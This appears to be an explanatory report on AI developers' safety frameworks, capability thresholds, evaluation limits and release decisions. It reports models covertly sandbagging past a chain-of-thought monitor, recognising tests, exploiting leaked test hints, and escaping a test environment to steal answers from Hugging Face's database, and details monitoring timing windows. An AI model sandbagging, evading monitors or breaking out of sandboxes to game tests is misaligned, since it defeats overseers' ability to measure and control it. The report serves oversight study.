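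Suppose the tests leave a 30 percent chance that a model is above the threshold. A developer that adds extra safeguards only when a model is more likely than not to be above the threshold would release this one without them, but a developer that accepts at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly ruling this out would have to add them.

The wording also affects a developer's incentive to test well. If safeguards are required only when tests prove a model is dangerous, a company can avoid them by testing badly, since weak tests seldom prove anything. When safeguards are required unless tests rule out danger, weak tests leave the company with more work, so it has a reason to build tests good enough to clear a safe model.

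OpenAI used the second wording for Astra on August 7, 2026, several weeks before its firm finding. It tightened its security requirements and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet them. Anthropic had relied on similar reasoning for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. OpenAI's framework comes close to stating this rule. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross one, and to protect a model during development if it forecasts the model will reach Critical.

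No test can exclude every possibility, so a developer using the "cannot rule out" rule has to decide how much doubt it will accept. A very strict developer would never clear any model. The rule works best when the required safeguards already exist, because a false alarm then does little harm. It is much harder to follow when the response is to halt development, since a false alarm could set the developer back by months.

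### How early a warning has to come

To leave a large enough buffer below a threshold, a developer needs a warning score at which it starts preparing safeguards. It can find that score by working backwards from five numbers:

- T, the test score that corresponds to the capability threshold
- g, the number of points that scores grow each month
- D, the number of months between tests
- L, the number of months it takes to prepare the safeguards
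- e, the elicitation gap, meaning the points that better elicitation would add to the score

The developer has to allow for growth during both D and L, and then for the elicitation gap:

warning score ≤ T − g(D + L) − e

With illustrative values of T = 80, g = 4, D = 3, L = 2 and e = 8, the warning score is at most 80 − 4 × (3 + 2) − 8 = 52.

To see why the warning score has to be this low, suppose a model scores 51 in January, just under it. The developer does nothing and tests again in April, when the model scores 63. The developer then starts preparing safeguards, which are ready in June. By then the model scores 71, and an attacker better at elicitation could get it to score 79, one point below the threshold.

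If growth doubles to 8 points a month, the warning score falls to 80 − 8 × 5 − 8 = 32. If a developer kept the old warning score of 52, its model would go from 51 in January to 75 in April and 91 in June, or 99 with better elicitation. It would be far above the threshold before the safeguards were ready.

At the original rate of growth, the developer can also raise the warning score from 52 to 60 by testing every month instead of every three months, or by having the safeguards ready in advance. But if growth is 8 points a month, tests are three months apart and the safeguards take six months to build, the warning score is 80 − 8 × 9 − 8 = 0. No score then gives a useful warning, so the developer has to start building safeguards whatever the test results are.

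This formula assumes steady growth, but scores on real tests often grow unevenly. OpenAI has an internal set of 22 challenges in which a model must break out of restricted software environments or defeat similar protections. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved one of them and Astra solved ten, a jump of 41 percentage points. The margin in the example above is 28 points. A developer must also estimate growth from past models, so its warning score will be too high if progress is speeding up.

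### What weakens the tests

A test becomes saturated when models score so well that their results no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. The test may still show that a model has passed a threshold, but it can't show by how much, or how fast models are improving. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired both of the automated tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because models had saturated them. It is considering retiring two of its four biology tests, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, for the same reason.

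AI systems can saturate benchmarks quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they could reproduce the results in one research benchmark about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and saturated it fifteen months later. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

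Errors in a test can have the opposite effect. OpenAI dropped one test of AI research ability partly because some of its problems could not be solved under the test's conditions. No model could score 100 percent on such a test, so a model that solved every solvable problem would still appear to have room for improvement.

Contamination occurs when a model has already seen a test, or very similar material, during training. OpenAI believes contamination may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers had given it, then used a different flaw in the same software that it had memorized. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, so memorization alone can't explain its lead.

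A contaminated test usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which would lead a developer to be too careful. Clues in the test can have the same effect. In a test of protein binding, OpenAI gave models five candidates without telling them that only one was right. Some early versions of Astra inferred this from a name testers had left in the computer environment. The final version scored 0 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for Sol, a difference that is hard to explain as a real loss of ability. OpenAI has retired the test.

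Some models recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, found signs of this in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Such a model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This mainly affects tests of whether a model is inclined to do harm, but it also affects tests of ability if the model can choose to do badly. OpenAI's measurements of how models reason about their graders cover only the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they would miss any awareness the model did not write down.

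Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is especially serious when testing for a capability threshold, because it can make a dangerous model look safe. To study whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI told the models Astra and Sol to do worse on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. It then had an automated monitor check each model's chain of thought for signs of sandbagging.

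When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, but nearly all of Sol's. On a set of 50 programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice also did poorly, even though it could see the models' actions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra did try to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

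One possible reason is that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol does. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about what its chain of thought should contain in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol, although Astra's control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.

These experiments show that Astra can hide sandbagging when told to, but they are not evidence that it did so in its real capability tests. When OpenAI told Astra that its chain of thought was being monitored, but didn't ask it to avoid detection, the model did not hide its sandbagging. Still, the difference in accuracy was about 16 points. If e in the earlier example were 16 instead of 8, the warning score would fall from 52 to 44.

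Under OpenAI's framework, the company can respond to sandbagging either by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using a conservative upper bound on what the model would score without sandbagging. Both are difficult if the company doesn't know that the model is sandbagging.

### Measuring automated AI research

Automated AI research is the hardest capability to test. Both companies' thresholds depend at least partly on how much AI speeds up a whole company's work, which no test of a single model can measure directly.

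OpenAI uses tasks from its own work as a substitute for measuring AI self-improvement directly. In one test, a model has to find the causes of 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 percent, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Other tests ask a model to speed up the training of a small language model on one chip, or to improve an existing model within five hours. OpenAI points out that success with small models doesn't show that a model can run training at frontier scale. It concluded that Astra does not reach High in AI self-improvement.

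Both companies now also publish measurements from their own workplaces. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covered how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure depends on what counts as leading, which Anthropic decided using ratings from its own models.

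A share of the work is also very different from a rate of progress. If that 26 percent had once taken 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, the same work would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). But a company could double its speed with a smaller share if AI had removed the steps that held up the rest.

OpenAI published its own figures the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agents' time for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

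This announcement came three days after OpenAI found Astra to be below the High threshold. That threshold describes a mid-career engineer, so an intern could fall short of it. But the two descriptions are close enough that the finding depends heavily on how much help the agents still need. OpenAI reported that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

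In November, OpenAI estimated in a second *Research acceleration* (2026) report that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

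That unevenness matters because the slowest steps can limit the whole process. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Kwa, a researcher at METR, likewise argues that a large increase in code need not mean an equally large increase in research progress. For example, if coding took half of a researcher's time and became instantaneous, the same project would still take half as long as before.

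Researchers disagree widely about how much faster work speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough, which would put a fourfold gain close to the threshold.

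METR (2026) had already criticized the evidence for the conclusion on this threshold in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and question framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal tests and Anthropic's monitoring for acceleration.

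METR then tried to measure the acceleration itself. From August to October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the recent growth rate of Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

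Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates of the acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. But the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

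Anthropic's conclusion changed over these months. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and it considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

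In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. An estimate slightly below 2 does not cross Anthropic's threshold. If Anthropic had instead asked whether it could rule out a doubling, its private estimate would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed in August.

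Some researchers are looking for a simpler measure of progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so a developer could add new abilities at that stage without changing the loss.

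## Safeguards and the release decision

Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to choose safeguards, find out whether they work and decide whether to release the model. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm. For each, it picks safeguards, a way to measure how well they work and a result that would count as good enough. For example, if the company plans to ban users who ask for help with weapons, those users might come back under new names. The company could set a limit on how many new accounts would be acceptable, then hire testers to open as many as they can before being detected.

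The threshold determines which kinds of safeguard a model needs. At the High threshold, OpenAI requires tighter security in every area and protection against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks. It requires protection against a misaligned model only in the cyberattack area. A model that is High only in AI self-improvement therefore needs only tighter security, even though it would be helping to build its successors. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that he would tentatively prefer the company to guard against misalignment in self-improvement too.

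Development has to halt at the Critical level because the framework does not yet specify the safeguards for it. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still planning the update in August 2026, when tests first suggested that Astra might have reached Critical.

### Stopping malicious users

OpenAI can defend a release by arguing that malicious users could not get dangerous help from the model (which it calls robustness), that monitoring would catch them in time (usage monitoring), or that the people with access would not misuse it (trust-based access).

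To make a model robust against misuse, developers train it to refuse harmful requests and may remove dangerous material from its training data. They test these safeguards through red-teaming, in which experts or automated systems try to defeat them, or by paying members of the public to find jailbreaks. Other AI models monitor requests and answers, blocking some and passing others to human investigators, who can ban the user. Developers can measure the share of harmful requests the monitors catch and how long staff take to fix a new jailbreak. They can also base access on trust, by checking customers' identities or by releasing a model to a small group first and widening access if no abuse appears.

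OpenAI requires at least one of these claims to hold for each plausible known route to severe harm. A developer can combine them, but a second safeguard may add less than it seems to. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, and a monitor working alone would catch 95 percent. If the two fail independently, 1 in 200 harmful requests gets through (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005). But an attacker might write in a code that defeats both. If every request that gets past the monitor also gets past the model, 1 in 20 gets through. Someone making ten separate attempts would then have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 5 percent. Testers who attacked each safeguard alone would measure the same 90 and 95 percent in both cases, so they have to attack the whole system as well.

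### Containing a misaligned model

A misaligned model could cause severe harm without any malicious user. OpenAI lists five claims that it could make about this danger, and again one may be enough for a given route:

- Lack of autonomous capability: the model can't carry out the harmful task on its own.
- Value alignment: it applies human values even in new situations, and shows very few signs of deception or scheming.
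- Instruction alignment: it understands and follows its instructions, and these rule out the harm.
- Oversight: people and other AI systems would detect a harmful action and prevent it.
- System architecture: the model lacks the access or permissions it would need.

Claims about a model's values or obedience depend on what the model would do when nobody is checking. Oversight and restricted access can work even if the model has bad aims, which makes them easier to test. For instance, OpenAI suggests that red-teamers could train an agent to be as hostile as they like, or play a hostile agent themselves, and see whether the monitors catch it.

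To assess value alignment, OpenAI would consider tests of the model's behavior and the record of earlier models. Stein-Perlman is very concerned about this approach, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would appear in testing. If a model did something catastrophic once per million actions, a test of 100,000 actions would show no catastrophes about 90 percent of the time. A company whose agents took 100 million actions could expect about 100 catastrophes. Stein-Perlman thinks claims about oversight and architecture could be good, but expects OpenAI's assessments of them to be seriously flawed unless it works out more details.

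In August 2026 OpenAI reported that detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, roughly every word, and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. The system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The combined hour is much shorter than the 29 hours Astra needed to break into a browser, but a model could still copy a file to another computer in that time.

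The emphasis of safeguards changes over a model's life. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolated test environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use; and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

### Protecting the weights, and how ASL-3 compares

OpenAI's High standard for security is mostly a list of good practices. The company must use several layers of defense, give employees only the access their jobs require, have more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure, keep staff on call around the clock and hire outside auditors. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody can judge how secure a company is from principles like these. OpenAI could instead say which attackers it expects to withstand and which it does not, an idea Stein-Perlman takes from Anthropic's policy.

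Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, describes the ASL-3 safeguards in detail. Anthropic first applied them to a model that same month.

| Danger | OpenAI's High standard | Anthropic's ASL-3, version 2.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious users | Robustness, monitoring or trusted access must deal with every plausible known route to severe harm | Red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe; the company must also monitor use and fix jailbreaks quickly |
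| Misaligned model | At least one of the five claims above must deal with each plausible known route | No requirement; a separate threshold for automated research called for a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable |
| Theft of the weights | Good security practices, with no list of attackers | Strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against the most capable state programs or sophisticated insiders |

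ASL-3 is the more informative standard on theft because it specifies what it does not cover, so readers can see that a determined intelligence agency might still be able to steal the weights. OpenAI's standard is broader, since it includes misalignment, but it is harder to fail. Anthropic's current policy recommends a strong argument about risk instead, which gives a developer more freedom in how to meet it.

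### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI gathers its evidence on safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. The company expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those it has already built and tested.

The Safety Advisory Group reads this report alongside the Capabilities Report and the threat model. It also considers what other developers' models already make possible, which could bring in the framework's marginal-risk clause. The group can then reach one of three findings:

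- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommends the release.
- It needs further tests of how well the safeguards work.
- The safeguards are not sufficient, and it recommends better ones or different conditions for the release.

Even the negative finding is meant to show how the release could go ahead. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

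The group has no power to block a release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group can't "filibuster".

Only the board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require the chief executive to wait for the board, so a reversal could come after the release, which would be too late if OpenAI had published the weights.

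Stein-Perlman expects OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants, and doubts that the advisory group or the board would object, or that an objection would succeed. OpenAI paused training in August 2026, which shows that it will sometimes accept costly delays. But the pause is weak evidence against Stein-Perlman's prediction, because nobody has reported that the group or the board imposed it on an unwilling chief executive.

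These checks also depend on employees being willing to raise concerns about possible violations of the framework. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the advisory group and the board's committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking information to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. This is only their side of the story.

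### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had divided this work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly called the change streamlining before a stock market listing (see also Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The change came a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

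OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article without first asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when The Next Web added this response on August 18.

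The two accounts agree that senior people in different parts of the company now lead the work on each risk. They disagree about whether these people still form a team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. An overview matters because strong cyber abilities can weaken the company's control of every other risk, and specialists in a single area could miss that connection. Neither account changes who makes the release decision, because the framework assigns the job of advising on releases to the Safety Advisory Group.

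### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those Anthropic had already introduced. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, decided together whether to release a model. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. They did not need approval from either.

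Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, when a model reached a Critical Capability Level, the company had to develop safeguards and a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards were adequate. It could make the model generally available only after an internal governance body accepted the safety case. The February 2025 version named several councils within Google DeepMind and Google that could review the company's response.

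On paper, reviewers at Google DeepMind could stop a release by withholding approval, and Anthropic's scaling officer shared in the decision. OpenAI's advisory group has to persuade the chief executive or rely on the board to intervene. In each case, the reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model, or for its parent.

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

OpenAI's first framework tested safeguards by repeating the dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards in place. If the model scored low enough, the company could release it. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. Stein-Perlman explains that safeguards usually work when a tester asks a dangerous question directly, but users can get around them with a jailbreak. The current framework therefore assesses each safeguard separately, using evidence such as red-teaming, the monitors' past performance and the time needed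 to fix jailbreaks.

OpenAI promises to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but its framework contains no such numbers and does not state how much risk may remain overall. Stein-Perlman's main objection is that the framework therefore gives no level of assurance, meaning how strong the evidence must be before OpenAI accepts that a safeguard works. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk gives almost no information about what High requires in particular, because developers should do that for any dangerous model. Stein-Perlman concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

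A developer could state a level of assurance as a maximum failure rate for its safeguards and a degree of confidence that the true rate is lower. If red-teamers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help and all of them fail, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that such attempts succeed less than 1 percent of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 failed attempts. "Sufficiently" could mean either of these standards, or a weaker one such as a week of testing by a few experts.

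Such a number would still depend on the assumption that real attackers are no better than the testers, and one published jailbreak could raise the failure rate overnight. OpenAI presents its safeguards and tests as illustrations and notes that many of the techniques need more research, so a figure written in April 2025 might have become outdated. Stein-Perlman also considers biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw the model, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before larger-scale misuse occurred.

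That argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for a pandemic, where a single success could be catastrophic. For the same reason, Stein-Perlman doubts that the number of jailbreaks found in earlier models is useful evidence of whether safeguards would stop a skilled team that needs to succeed only once. OpenAI already has to choose a threshold for each safeguard. It could answer much of the objection by publishing those thresholds before testing begins, without putting permanent figures in its framework.

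### Safety cases

A safety case requires a developer to explain why its evidence is good enough. For a chatbot near the biological threshold, the main claim might be that releasing it to the public will not noticeably increase the chance of an attack by novices. The developer would break this into smaller claims, such as that users cannot get around the chatbot's refusals and that thieves cannot steal its weights. Each claim needs evidence and an argument connecting the two. If the evidence is 300 failed attacks by red-teamers, the developer has to explain why real attackers would not be more skilled or more patient. A reviewer can reject that explanation without disputing the test results.

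British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with any future regulation.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they gain abilities.

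OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover how a developer trains a model to behave, isolates it and monitors it, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI wants developers to repair training tasks that models could cheat on, track whether models recognize tests and change their behavior, and keep records that nobody can alter. It also wants training runs to pause automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time.

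Before a training run, another staff member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run to hold them accountable for its safety. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. These rules are stricter than the framework's procedure for releases, under which even the full Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a finished model from going on sale.

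*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for AI still lack much of what engineers in other industries would expect. Its main criticism is that most work on these safety cases focuses on the moment of release. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of design choices made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it supply only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong.

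Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments. In one published template for an AI safety case, evidence appeared directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. But a model's failure on a set of hacking tasks is little evidence about new attacks unless the developer can explain why those tasks are representative. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the safety case to justify a decision it has already made. To avoid this, engineers systematically identify hazards, assess, control and monitor the risk from each one, and set out what level of risk is acceptable. They then base the safety case on that work.

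OpenAI's guidelines came out later and address some of these criticisms. They apply during training, when the developer can still change how it builds the model, and the dissent report makes it harder for a team to write a case that only confirms its own plans. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, because a choice made in training can create a danger that appears only when the model is used. If OpenAI writes one case for a training run and uses a different procedure to judge the release, reviewers could miss such a danger.

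## What happened when models reached a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had finished models that might have crossed a capability threshold. In the first few cases, the company had the required safeguards ready and released the model with them. Astra was a harder case because its test results in August 2026 suggested a capability level for which OpenAI's framework specified no safeguards.

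| Model | Date | What the developer found | What happened to the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out its threshold for known weapons | Went ahead with ASL-3 safeguards and no announced delay |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology, as a precaution | Went ahead with High safeguards and no announced delay |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Went ahead in OpenAI's own products; full developer access came later |
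| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Strong cyber ability, for which Anthropic has no threshold | Selected organizations only; a safer version followed in June |
| GPT-6 Astra | August to September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Went ahead 27 days after OpenAI's first warning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | Cancelled |

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

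On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never applied to a model before. The relevant threshold covered help with known weapons, including radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic had ruled out that any of its earlier models had crossed this threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed it.

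Part of the evidence was a trial in which participants tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Writing a plan is much easier than producing a weapon, so the trial couldn't show that the model would make a real attack succeed. But the result made it hard for Anthropic to argue that the model made no serious difference.

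The policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model past the threshold, and allowed Anthropic to apply them before it was sure a model had passed it. The company added classifiers that blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, on the same day under the older ASL-2 standard, because it could still rule out that Sonnet 4 had passed the threshold.

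Of the recorded cases, this one is the closest to what early proposals for such frameworks described. Anthropic had written the standard and built the safeguards in advance, so it could apply them before it was sure the model had reached the threshold. If the model had turned out to be below the threshold, the safeguards would have wrongly blocked some questions, and Anthropic would have done some security work that it would have needed for a later model anyway.

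### OpenAI's first High findings

When OpenAI published its current framework in April 2025, it wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but it expected this to change soon. By June its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

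In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer to carry out tasks. It was the first model for which OpenAI's framework required High-level security and protection against misuse before release. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, but treated its capability as High as a precaution. The company announced the decision and released the product on the same day.

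OpenAI used the same reasoning in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. A watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing the model, and therefore violating a California law. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

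The framework's wording allows such a dispute. In one column, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity. The neighboring column, which explains the danger, describes models that could get around the company's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to pursue a long series of steps without human direction. Someone who reads the two columns together could conclude that a model needs the safeguards only if it also has that autonomy, which OpenAI lists among its research areas and for which it has set no High or Critical level. The stricter reading, that every model at this level needs the safeguards, fits the text better because the requirement itself contains no such condition. But the looser reading is not absurd, and OpenAI can choose between them because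 it drafts, interprets and applies the rule itself.

High findings have since become routine. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI treated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High in both biology and cybersecurity and reused its safeguards from the previous generation. OpenAI had said that most releases would follow this pattern.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had models of similar ability. This restriction was much tighter than any that had resulted from a model reaching a threshold.

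Anthropic's framework did not require the company to withhold the model. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no level of cyber ability could have triggered such a requirement. When Anthropic announced the model, it said its decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. It had looked at what the model could do and made a separate judgment.

The case is therefore evidence that a developer may hold back a model when no rule requires it to. It also shows a gap in the framework. Anthropic had set no conditions in advance for the ability that worried it most, so outsiders had no published standard for when the restriction should end. In June the company released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, described that release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.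 If OpenAI had built the same model, it would have had to test the model against the Critical level and halt development if the model reached that level.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI faced that situation a few months later, just after some of its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High in cybersecurity, and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. The test measured their ability to exploit software flaws. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and took them from its production database. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity.

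The damage was far below the framework's definition of severe harm, but the incident happened during the kind of testing that the framework calls for. OpenAI reported that later tests suggested its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in, but the company had switched them off to measure the models' full ability. The framework's gates apply to release, large-scale internal use and, at the Critical level, development. At the High level, they did not clearly cover a short internal test, where the models were strongest and least restrained.

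OpenAI also did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It had focused on internal use and the largest training runs.

The incident also leaves open whether the prototype met the Critical threshold. A model meets it if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In this case, models told to solve a test found their own route through two companies' systems. The answer depends on whether those systems were "hardened" and how much of the work the prototype did. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it did not put the prototype in that category, but it has not explained why. It did deactivate and encrypt the prototype and restrict researchers' access to it.

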